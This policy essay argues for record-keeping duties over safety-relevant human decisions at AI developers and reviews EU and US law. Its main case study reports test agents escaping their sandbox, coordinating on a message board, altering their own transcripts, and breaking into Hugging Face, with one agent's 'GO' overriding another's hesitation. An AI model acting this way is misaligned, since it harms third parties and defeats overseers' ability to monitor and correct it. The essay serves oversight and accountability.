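# Record-keeping duties for safety-relevant instructions inside AI developers

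## What record-keeping duties are, and what happened at OpenAI in 2026

A record-keeping duty is an obligation to create records, keep existing ones, or show them to someone entitled to see them. Banks, hospitals and airlines have had such duties for decades. People inside AI companies give orders about systems that could do serious harm, and whether those orders should have to be recorded is an open policy question. Suppose an AI system escapes during a test and damages a third party's computers. Without records, it may be hard to establish who ordered the test, who objected, and who approved continuing it.

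The companies at issue are frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their models increasingly work as agents. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that, unlike a chatbot, can carry out tasks on its own for an extended period.

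Before releasing a model, a frontier developer runs capability tests to measure what it could do in dangerous fields such as computer hacking. The developer often switches off some of the model's safeguards for these tests, because refusals would hide what the model is able to do. Developers also publish safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the tests, safeguards and approvals required for different capabilities. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework.

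A safety-relevant instruction is a direction, approval, waiver or refusal by a person with authority that changes how a potentially dangerous model is trained, tested, safeguarded, contained or released. Examples include ordering a test, waiving a safeguard, approving a release or declining to stop a run.

### Documenting, retaining, producing

People tend to speak of "keeping records" as one thing. It covers three duties, and each can fail while the other two work perfectly.

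A duty to document requires people to record decisions that might otherwise be passed on only by word of mouth. Suppose a site manager phones a crane operator and tells him to make one more lift although the wind is over the limit. The load falls. The firm has kept all its papers and gives them to the inspector, but none mentions the phone call because nobody wrote it down. The inspector lacks a decision record, which is a written entry stating what someone decided, who decided it, when, on what evidence and over what objections. A decision record differs from a log, which a system makes automatically as events occur. The crane may well have logged the wind speed and the weight of the load to the second.

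A duty to retain requires keeping an existing record for a set time and in usable form. For example, a mechanic notes on a job card that a customer declined new brake pads. The garage throws its job cards away after twelve months, and the brakes fail two months later. The mechanic recorded the customer's decision, and the garage would gladly show the card to anyone who asked, but it no longer has the card.

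A duty to produce requires whoever holds a record to show it to an auditor, a regulator, a court or some other authorised reader. Without this duty, a landlord might keep an engineer's written report that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide on file for years. The tenants have no right to see the report and no inspector has the power to demand it, so the boiler goes on leaking. Producing a record need not mean publishing it, since in this example giving one inspector access would have been enough.

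### The decisions behind the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. The same day, METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published their own analysis of the agents' behaviour. They counted about 1,200 agents communicating on an improvised message board and about 700 joining the attack, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

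Both documents mostly describe what the agents did. Readers have to pick the human decisions out of OpenAI's report one at a time, and the earliest is the decision to run the test in its existing form.

The agents were working through ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. OpenAI ran it without the filters that stop its public products from doing high-risk hacking, and says it did so to measure the most its models could do. It also allowed some agents far more reasoning tokens (the units of text a model spends thinking a problem through) than its customers can buy. OpenAI later found that agents given more room to reason were more likely to end up on the message board. The report does not identify who chose the settings, by name or by job. OpenAI mentions the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that oversees the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations to the company's leadership,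 but only as part of the governance process that reviewed the investigation and the repairs. OpenAI does not say whether the group had approved the test beforehand.

The prompt that the agents received is missing too. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish it. ExploitGym comes with standard prompt templates, which a company can use as they are or rewrite, and OpenAI did not respond when Fortune asked about this.

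Agents had been leaving one another notes since mid-May. Around 26 May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and found instances of internet access that the rules did not allow. OpenAI does not say which team it was, whether the team told anyone, or whether anyone considered stopping the work.

Perhaps nobody made a decision. A team can notice something odd, treat it as a curiosity and go back to work, leaving no decision to document. If so, a rule that applied only when someone gave an order would have produced no record in late May. A rule that applied as soon as someone noticed something odd, and required somebody to write down what they planned to do about it, might have produced one.

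On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual network activity in the research environment. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board and moving through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI gives a role, a date and the content of the advice for this decision, but no reason. The advice could have been sensible given what the staff knew that day, because agents taking a hacking exam produce strange network traffic even when nothing is wrong. Or the staff may not have known what another team had seen a month earlier. An outsider cannot check either explanation. Presumably somebody with the power to stop the run heard the advice and let the run continue, but the report does not identify that person, even by job title, or mention any disagreement. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs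 weeks before Hugging Face breach* counts the May sighting and the June alert among several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The best documented of the human decisions came on **5 July**. Late on 4 July, the shared software service that the agents had been misusing stopped working under the load. The next day, responders found signs that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and preserved its storage. OpenAI clearly connects the responders' role, the evidence they found and the action they took. It doesn't say who gave the order or whether anyone opposed it, though there may have been little reason to oppose taking a broken and compromised service offline.

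OpenAI writes that, at that time, the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Yet eight days earlier, on 27 June, responders had connected an alert to such a message board. Either that finding never reached the leaders, or it did and they did not understand what it meant. Different people would be answerable for each failure. A dated record of the June advice, listing who received it, would show which one occurred.

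OpenAI's only statement about the restart is "Cyber evaluation workloads resumed on July 7." OpenAI does not give the name or role of anyone involved, the reason for the restart, or any conditions attached to its approval, and does not mention whether anyone was for or against it.

Whoever approved it may have had reasonable grounds. OpenAI had rebuilt the service and closed the weaknesses it knew about, and on 6 July three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service had failed. But at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were on the public internet again. The break-in at Hugging Face followed between 11 and 13 July. An investigator would probably want the reasoning behind this decision more than any other in the sequence.

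Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its data was safe. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, compared findings with Hugging Face, and realised that the two firms were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model that had done most of the damage.

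OpenAI's account describes the actions and most of the reasons clearly, but it identifies the people only as "responders" and "OpenAI". It leaves out what happened in the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns, including whether anybody argued for waiting. OpenAI writes that teams reported regularly to executive leadership during the response. Sam Altman, the chief executive, later said at a conference that he had received a message from a member of the security team who had seen nothing like it in their career, as Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reported in November.

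### A minute-by-minute account of the machines

OpenAI's report ends with a table of almost seventy events, each timed to the minute. Nearly all of them are steps taken by agents. The table does not include the late-May sighting, the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July.

The imbalance is at least partly innocent. Computers automatically log what software does, but a conversation between an on-call engineer and a manager goes unrecorded unless someone records it. Some agents tried to alter their own transcripts, though OpenAI found that the logs its monitors read were unaffected. The document also wasn't meant to explain what managers did. OpenAI calls it a technical report and writes that it is separately reviewing how it responds to this kind of incident.

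Critics still wanted that explanation. In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that the report contains essentially none of the models' reasoning in their own words and no reasoning by OpenAI employees. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) called the limits of the investigation "terrifying". The outside review could not provide the explanation because OpenAI had asked METR and Redwood to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excludes the May sighting and the June advice.

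There is a fair case for keeping some of this private. Naming an engineer who happened to be on call one Saturday in June would invite people online to blame the most junior person involved. That reason does not justify withholding the role of whoever approved the restart, or the grounds for it.

OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for incidents in which models misbehave, including who can pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve restoration. If those rights needed clarifying, some staff may not have known in June and July whose decision it was, which would have made it hard to record who approved it. Staff paged by OpenAI's new monitoring are now expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, staff could have let the June run continue only after finding that nothing was wrong. The published plan does not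 commit OpenAI to recording such findings, or who exercised a decision right and why.

### The warning emails

On 29 September 2026 The New York Times published an article by Sheera Frenkel, Dustin Volz and Dylan Freedman that told part of the human story missing from OpenAI's report. Other papers reprinted it, including DT Next and The Straits Times, a Singapore daily, which titled it *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026).

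The reporters wrote that, months before the intrusion, two employees emailed top executives to say they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives told them that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, who were not authorised to speak publicly, the company added no security measures in response. Staff also told the paper that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. This account does not connect Brockman or Stuckey to the advice of 27 June or the restart of 7 July.

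Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, replied that the company was committed to safety, took any security concern seriously and had internal channels for reporting concerns. He acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development. In the reply as DT Next printed it, he neither confirmed nor disputed the exchange with the two employees. The article discloses that The Times is suing OpenAI over copyright.

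If the account is right, "proceed, the schedule matters" was a very clear safety-relevant instruction, and two worried people recorded their objection to it simply by writing to their superiors, with no special duty to do so. That counts against any claim that AI companies leave no record of dissent unless the law requires one.

The OpenAI case is less reassuring about whether the executives' replies were recorded. The reporters cite messages they had seen as the source for the warnings, but don't say whether the executives answered in writing. An employee who fears an accident has good reason to put the fear in an email, while the person who tells that employee to carry on has less reason to write anything down. A duty to document would fall mainly on that second person. The emails came out because someone inside the company showed them to a journalist without permission, not because any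 duty required the company to produce them.

In another dispute, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in early October, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company told him the reason aloud, without details, and that "nothing was put in writing", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he lost his job for raising safety concerns. OpenAI denies this, and KJZZ quotes its statement that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". A dismissal is not a safety-relevant instruction in the usual sense, but a dated letter giving Korbak detailed reasons would at least have given outsiders a text to compare with each side's account.

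### What the public cannot see

These gaps don't prove that OpenAI lacks the records. Its responders opened a formal security incident on 5 July, which in most companies creates a file. KJZZ reports that OpenAI let METR and Redwood examine internal records, and Forlini puts the material at about 1,300 agent transcripts, along with conversations with staff. OpenAI may have a message from 27 June that explains why the run could continue, and another from 7 July that approves the restart with reasons and conditions. Those decisions may equally have been made by phone with no written record, and a reader of the technical report cannot tell which happened.

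OpenAI has been on notice to keep whatever records existed by early August. Fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman directing the company to preserve all materials relating to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Such a letter works as a duty to retain records that starts after the event. It can stop a company from deleting the June messages, but it cannot recover anything deleted in July or supply a reason that nobody recorded.

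People inside a company can also know about an incident for weeks while nobody outside knows there is anything to ask for. Earlier in 2026, a different group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki site. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it, and that unnamed employees acknowledged having known about it for weeks.

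## Which instructions count as safety-relevant

The OpenAI employees who knew for weeks about the hijacked German wiki may never have given or received an order about it. If so, a duty to record instructions would not have covered them. Covering them by requiring a record of everything that anyone at OpenAI knew or said would create more records than the company could manage. Anyone drafting a rule has to decide what it covers before debating how long to keep the records.

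### Authority, content and effect

An instruction is safety-relevant if someone with authority gives it, it concerns the handling of a potentially dangerous model, and it changes the risk.

Authority can mean a formal right to decide or the practical power to make something happen. Practical power is the better criterion for a record-keeping duty, because a duty that covered only formal authority would miss people who have the power without the right. For example, an on-call engineer with no right to keep a test running may still be able to keep it running by telling others it can continue. Similarly, a programmer may have the password needed to rewrite a chatbot's instructions without having the right to change them.

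The content requirement exempts most of what a company does from the duty. The duty does not cover an order to redesign the website, for example, but it does cover an order to give test agents a shared password, because that affects how well the agents are contained.

The effect requirement excludes an instruction that only repeats a rule already in force, such as "follow the testing policy". It should not exclude instructions that lower the risk. For example, if responders stop a run, whoever later approves a restart has to address their reasons for stopping.

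Some forms of instruction leave far fewer traces than others. A direction, such as telling a team to run ExploitGym on a new model, usually leaves many because people have to act on it. An approval allows someone else's proposal to go ahead. It also gives both people an excuse, because the approver can say they relied on the proposer, and the proposer can say they waited for approval.

A waiver lifts a rule or a safeguard in a particular case. OpenAI's choice to run ExploitGym without its production protections comes close to one, although OpenAI has not pointed to any rule that required those protections in internal tests. The choice mattered a great deal. After the intrusion, OpenAI measured how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it while working on ExploitGym. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that tendency can fall more than a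 hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual system prompt (the standing text that a developer puts in front of every conversation) and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). OpenAI gives one figure for the two together, so an outsider can't tell which accounts for most of the reduction.

Refusals are the easiest instructions to leave out of the record. When a manager declines a request for more monitoring, everything carries on as before, so the refusal changes the risk only compared with what would have happened if the manager had agreed.

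A standing instruction, such as a system prompt or the task of a long-running agent, stays in effect even though the person who wrote it may have moved to another team without recording the reason for it.

### A list, a threshold or a rank

The simplest boundary is a list of decision types. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of three for an outside supervisor with the power to halt a frontier developer's work: starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power, releasing a model above a stated capability level, and allowing autonomous agents to operate outside a sandbox (a sealed test environment). Staff can learn such a list quickly, and an auditor can check whether every listed action has a record. But it would have produced no record of the June alert at OpenAI, because the agents got out of the sandbox without anyone there allowing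 it.

The same authors want a much broader rule for decision records than for stops. They describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, and they want records of the earlier ones, such as which training environments a developer filtered, which evaluations it ran and which incidents it classed as minor. The last of these would cover the advice of 27 June. But even a long list misses decisions that its drafters did not foresee, and in early 2026 few drafters would have thought of agents leaving each other notes in a software store.

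A risk threshold avoids this by covering any type of instruction that raises the chance of serious harm above some level. But somebody has to estimate the risk first, so the rule works only when the people applying it are already worried. If OpenAI's on-call staff thought in June that the agents' behaviour was harmless, they would have placed their own advice below the threshold and recorded nothing.

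The threshold is easier to apply if it depends on things people can observe. OpenAI is drawing up escalation triggers, including attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents, and bypassing another company's security controls. Staff can see that agents are exchanging messages even if they disagree about how dangerous that is. A developer can also set the threshold by model. OpenAI now requires monitoring of models' written reasoning in certain kinds of training and testing once a model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the intrusion. A recording duty could use the same cut-off. A cut-off based on public release would have missed the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI never intended to release it.

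The remaining option is to record every decision made by people above a certain rank. This would include an executive's reply to a worried employee, however informal, but it would miss every decision by on-call staff. It would also give executives a reason to leave awkward decisions to people just below that rank. Rank is more useful for deciding who must sign a decision that already needs a record. Rosenbacke and colleagues want that person to be senior enough that their name on the record matters.

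The most workable rule would probably list the decision types and observable triggers that require a record, and apply to models above a capability cut-off. One record could cover thousands of test runs under the same settings, and staff would write another when someone changed the settings or a trigger occurred.

### Hard cases

According to a New York Times article reprinted by DT Next, two OpenAI employees raised a specific worry about monitoring, and executives told them that tests had to go as fast as possible. In that setting the reply was a refusal to act on the worry, though the executives might say they were only expressing a general wish for speed. If an executive said the same thing to a full auditorium, it probably would be only a general wish. If a manager in the audience then cut a test short because of the speech, the manager's decision is what would need to be recorded, with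 the speech given as the reason.

Advice is harder to classify, because an adviser can truthfully claim to have decided nothing. OpenAI writes that on 27 June its on-call staff "advised" that stopping the run was not required. In The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, the same staff "decided" it. A follow-up letter to OpenAI from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, uses the phrase "evaluations were allowed to", which doesn't identify who allowed them. These verbs describe three different events with different people responsible. Advice on whether to stop should count as safety-relevant whenever work continues in reliance on it. The record should then name the adviser and the person who accepted the advice, or state that nobody accepted it and the run continued.

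A cut to a safety team's budget should count as a safety-relevant instruction when it removes a check that the company has told people it performs. Any such cut comes from someone with authority and may well raise the risk, but it does not usually concern a particular model, and counting every budget line that might affect safety would extend the duty to all of the finance department's work. OpenAI, for instance, now promises to page staff at any hour about its most severe alerts, so a budget cut that left nobody on call at night would in effect waive that promise.

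A rule based on defined triggers would require an entry even when nobody makes a decision, as may have happened at OpenAI in late May. The entry could read "no action, because the access looked like a configuration error". Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something similar for their outside supervisor, whose decisions not to intervene would also be recorded.

In an emergency, writing the record first could delay the response. The same paper calls for a record "before it is acted on, not after", but if a developer applied that to a shutdown, agents would keep moving through the network while an engineer filled in a form. A spoken order to stop should take effect at once, with a written entry within hours. A restart is rarely so urgent. OpenAI lost some testing time between 5 and 7 July 2026, and an hour spent writing down why it was safe to resume would have added little to the delay. Developers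 should therefore record an order before acting on it if it raises the risk, but can act first if it lowers the risk.

According to OpenAI, during the Hugging Face intrusion an AI agent was going to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems but paused, reasoning that it should not attack an outside company. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

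No person had authorized the second agent to approve anything, so its "GO" was not a safety-relevant instruction. It belongs in a log, while the decision records should cover the human choices that made the exchange possible, such as which credentials the agents received. The answer changes when a company deliberately puts one agent in charge of others. In some tests, OpenAI enables features that let models delegate work to other agents. An instruction passed down such a chain carries authority delegated by a person, and the record should be traceable to that person.

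### Grok's system prompt

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users publicly on the social network X. At about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May 2025, somebody changed its system prompt there. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI called the change an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's internal policies and core values.

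Changes to Grok's prompt were already supposed to pass through code review at xAI, in which another person checks an edit before it goes live. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's admission that this process "was circumvented in this incident" and reports that xAI reversed the change.

As a decision record, the statement has gaps. It gives the time almost to the minute but describes the wording only vaguely, and it doesn't explain how the person got around the review or why they wanted the change. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) points out that xAI also did not disclose who was responsible. Without that, a reader cannot tell whether the employee acted alone or had a senior person's private encouragement.

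The case also shows why a definition based on formal authority would fail. If only authorised people can give safety-relevant instructions, an unauthorised change to a model used by the public needs no decision record. The person needed only access to make the change. A rule with a high risk threshold would leave this episode out, because a chatbot repeating a political claim is a long way from an AI system that could help build a weapon. But a more dangerous instruction would take the same route into the system prompt.

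xAI made three promises. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, it would publish its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could comment on every change. It would add checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review. And it would set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that its automated systems had missed. There was a precedent. In February 2025 Grok had briefly censored certain sources, and xAI had blamed an unauthorised change then too.

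xAI kept the first promise quickly. The Decoder (2025) reported that the prompts were already on GitHub when Grok caused its next controversy by questioning the historical consensus on how many people died in the Holocaust. xAI had not yet clarified whether the change of 14 May was to blame. Even though the prompt was public, people outside the company could not tell which instruction, if any, had produced the answer.

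A worse episode followed in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, some of them praising Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed a code update that had unexpectedly reactivated retired instructions. It said the update was live for 16 hours, which suggests that the promised round-the-clock monitoring failed or that the monitors lacked the power to act. The episode is weaker evidence against the promised review, because xAI did not claim that anyone had bypassed it this time. The instructions came back through other code, so a review of prompt edits might not have caught them. Publishing a prompt shows its current text and when it changed, but not who requested a change, who approved it, or whether a colleague objected.

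### A record with five stages

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a form for recording those missing facts. It covers five stages: the evidence and its source, any challenge made in advance (with the challenger's name and argument), the decision and its owner, the chance of stopping or reversing it, and the outcome. The owner has to be an individual whom others can question later, not a committee or a job title.

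The second stage is the most demanding. Someone whose pay and promotion do not depend on the decision going through has to challenge it before it is made, and the record has to show whether the owner accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. The paper raises a concern about companies that log the objection afterwards, because such a record would prove that somebody had listened to the critic but not that the critic could have changed the decision.

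The record is meant to exist before anyone acts, but the fifth stage can't be recorded in advance. In practice, the owner would complete the first four stages beforehand and return later for the fifth. The fifth is easy to skip once a project has moved on, so the form needs a date for completing it.

An outside supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary stating that the record exists, who owned the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The summary would leave out the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without fear of reprisal. A company could withhold more only for a stated reason and period.

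For standing instructions, the paper also proposes a register of agents. Each agent gets a named owner, a one-line purpose in the owner's own words, only the permissions that purpose requires, and an expiry date after which it stops unless someone renews it. A separate monitoring system records what the agent does, because an agent should not keep its own log. The paper compares this with a power of attorney, which gives a named person limited, revocable control in writing.

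The expiry date is probably the most useful of the four entries. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a 2026 survey in which 82 per cent of organisations had discovered unapproved agents running, while only a fifth had a set procedure for shutting down old ones. A vendor of control tools commissioned the survey, and Rosenbacke and colleagues treat its numbers as rough. xAI's retired instructions are a reason to put expiry dates on system prompts too, so that old text cannot return to use unless someone renews it.

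OpenAI's technical report contains about half the information needed for a register entry on the agents in the ExploitGym tests. It includes the purpose, which was to measure hacking ability, and the permissions, which included a shared password for Artifactory, the internal service from which agents fetched software. It does not include an owner or an expiry date.

The proposal is untested. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that the theories they draw on do not show that it would work, and they disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review. They also accept that a record alone provides only answerability.

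### The 27 June advice as a specimen

The form below is filled in with a real decision to make it easier to judge. The entries come from OpenAI's account of the June alert and its aftermath. "Blank" means the account does not give the information, though OpenAI may well have it internally.

| Stage | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Signal | On 27 June 2026 a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep (a search across a network for ways in) in the research environment |
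| Evidence | Finding | An ExploitGym run was using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network |
| Evidence | Advice | Stopping the run was not required |
| Evidence | Who investigated and advised | "Responders" and "on-call response staff"; names and teams blank |
| Evidence | Grounds for the advice | Blank |
| Evidence | Earlier warnings considered | Blank |
| Challenge | Who objected, and what they said | Blank |
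| Challenge | Answer to the objection | Blank |
| Decision | What the owner decided | Blank |
| Decision | Name of the owner | Blank |
| Decision | Date and time | Blank |
| Decision | Conditions for continuing | Blank |
| Reversal | Who could stop the run, and how | Blank |
| Reversal | What a stop could no longer undo | Blank |
| Aftermath | What happened next | Heavy agent activity in Artifactory continued; the service failed late on 4 July, and OpenAI took it offline on 5 July |
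| Aftermath | When the run ended | Blank |
| Aftermath | Review of the advice | OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response; findings blank |

Eleven of the seventeen fields are blank, including every field under challenge, decision and reversal. The advice fits under evidence, because a decision-maker would take it into account. The form makes the empty decision stage harder to overlook than a sentence about what staff "advised" does.

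Some blanks are ambiguous. For example, an empty challenge field could mean that nobody objected or that OpenAI chose not to mention an objection. A working form should therefore require people to write "none" when they have nothing to report in a field.

The field for recording the reasons behind the advice might have made the most difference at the time. OpenAI's later investigation found that agents had obtained administrator-level access to Artifactory at 20:15 UTC on 26 June, the day before the alert. The report says that responders on 5 July "this time" found signs of such access, which suggests that the June responders had not. If the form had required the June responders to list what they had and had not checked, someone might have noticed that nobody had looked at the administrator accounts. But they might also have just written "no sign of compromise", since a form can't ensure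 that a tired engineer on a Saturday will answer carefully.

CyberScoop reported that Senator Josh Hawley has since asked OpenAI for some of the missing entries. He gave the company until 1 October 2026 to supply internal communications and the reasoning behind its leaders' decisions about the hack. If nobody wrote down the reasoning in June, OpenAI will have to rely on people's memories to explain it.

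## What AI laws and company policies already require

Senator Hawley had to ask OpenAI for its leaders' reasoning because no American law had required the company to record it or send it to anyone. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed rules for frontier developers that require companies to write a good deal down. The important questions about each law are what a company must write, how long it must keep the record, who may see it, and whether the duty covers individual instructions or only the resulting policy, test or report.

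### Logs for high-risk systems in Europe

The EU AI Act has the most explicit logging rules of these laws, but they apply mainly to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores people for credit or recognises faces. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their life. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 18 requires the provider to keep its technical and quality-management documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. National authorities can demand both the logs and the documentation.

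Suppose a firm sells software that ranks job applicants, and a product manager tells the engineers to remove a bias check because it slows the program down. The logs will show the program running, and the technical documentation should describe the program as it now works. Neither has to show that the manager gave the order or that an engineer objected. The Act does require the firm to document the responsibilities of managers and staff, but that only shows who is responsible for a type of decision.

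EU law does require names in one case, when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features. The system's logs must then identify the humans who verified the match. Those humans use the system and did not build it, but the rule shows that EU lawmakers were willing to require a name where they thought a single human judgement mattered enough.

The EU has postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

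### The European code for the most capable models

The Act covers frontier developers mainly in a separate part on general-purpose models. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must assess and reduce that risk, secure the model and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties briefly, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's safety and security chapter, according to a comparison of the laws that METR updated in July 2026. Meta declined to sign, so it must show compliance by other means.

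The *Safety & Security Chapter*, available from the Future of Life Institute, comes closer than the other rules to requiring companies to record decisions. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must give the regulator, the European AI Office, a report that justifies the remaining risk. The report must describe how the company decided to proceed, and whether and how outside evaluators influenced that decision. It must also include the system prompt, so the AI Office receives the text of one important standing instruction, but not the name of whoever wrote it.

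A signatory must also assess, at least once a year, whether it has followed its own safety framework, including "any instances of, and reasons for, non-adherence". A waiver granted in March should appear in that assessment, but the assessment may come many months later, when the person who granted the waiver could give a better reason than the one they had at the time.

After a serious incident, a signatory to the Code must report the chain of events that directly or indirectly led to it and analyse the root cause, including the inputs used. For the Hugging Face intrusion, those inputs would include the ExploitGym prompt that OpenAI has not published. The chain of events could also include the advice of 27 June and the restart of 7 July, but the Code does not specify that human decisions belong in it.

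Measure 10.1 is the most important provision here. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* identifies it as covering the Act's extra documentation duties for systemic-risk models. The measure also requires signatories to keep track of the key decisions in their assessment and mitigation of systemic risk, and to show them to the AI Office on request.

That is a loose duty to document decisions. The Code does not define a key decision. It does not require the record to name the person who decided or anyone who objected, and it lets a company compile the information when the AI Office asks. A company that wrote up a July decision in October might claim to have complied, although "keep track" suggests it should have started earlier.

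Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must keep detailed records of their safety and risk management for at least ten years and incident documentation for at least five, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. They must also keep old versions of each model's general documentation for ten years after the model's release, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Artificial Intelligence Office publishes the final version of the GPAI Code*. An investigator could compare those versions to see what changed, but might not learn who wanted the change.

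The AI Office receives the model report without redactions, except any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary only where that helps to assess or reduce systemic risk.

The Code supports keeping records in advance because, by the time a company learns of a serious incident, the relevant information "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented". This passage is about information on models and incidents, but the argument is at least as strong for human decisions.

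The duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. The maximum fine is the same as for high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties fall on those with yearly revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, and publish a report with each new model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal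 use of their models. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026) quotes a clause that sets the penalty at up to $1 million per violation.

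California's whistleblower rules come closest to requiring a record of dissent. A large developer must give staff who work on risk an anonymous internal channel for reporting a substantial danger or a breach of the law. It must also send anyone who makes a report a monthly update on its investigation and what it has done. If the two OpenAI employees who emailed executives about monitoring had qualified and used such a channel, they could have expected monthly updates, not only a reply about the schedule. But the duty to respond applies only once an employee uses the channel, so the rules don't require a manager who overrules an ordinary objection to write anything.

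New York's RAISE Act closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires a more detailed framework and gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. An office within the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the internal-use summaries, which are exempt from New York's freedom-of-information law. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The final act omits the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes.

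The New York legislature originally passed a much stronger rule on records. Its June 2025 bill required a large developer to record the specific tests it used to assess a model, and their results, in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the tests. The developer had to keep these records for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years. The governor negotiated changes with lawmakers before signing the bill on 19 December 2025, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

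The amending bill, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed in January, repeals and replaces the entire earlier article, including its retention rule. The only retention rule in the new text requires a developer that redacts part of a document it has to publish to keep the unredacted information for five years. California has the same rule.

A developer that redacts nothing has nothing to keep under this rule, and neither state sets a retention period for documents that a company never has to publish, such as an internal approval. The penalty clauses are narrower. They cover only failing to publish or send a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident, or breaking the developer's own framework, so they don't apply to discarding the unredacted text.

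Even the lost rule would not have covered most instructions. If OpenAI's ExploitGym runs counted as part of an assessment, the rule could have required OpenAI to keep the settings and probably the prompt. It would not have required OpenAI to keep the name of the person who approved the restart.

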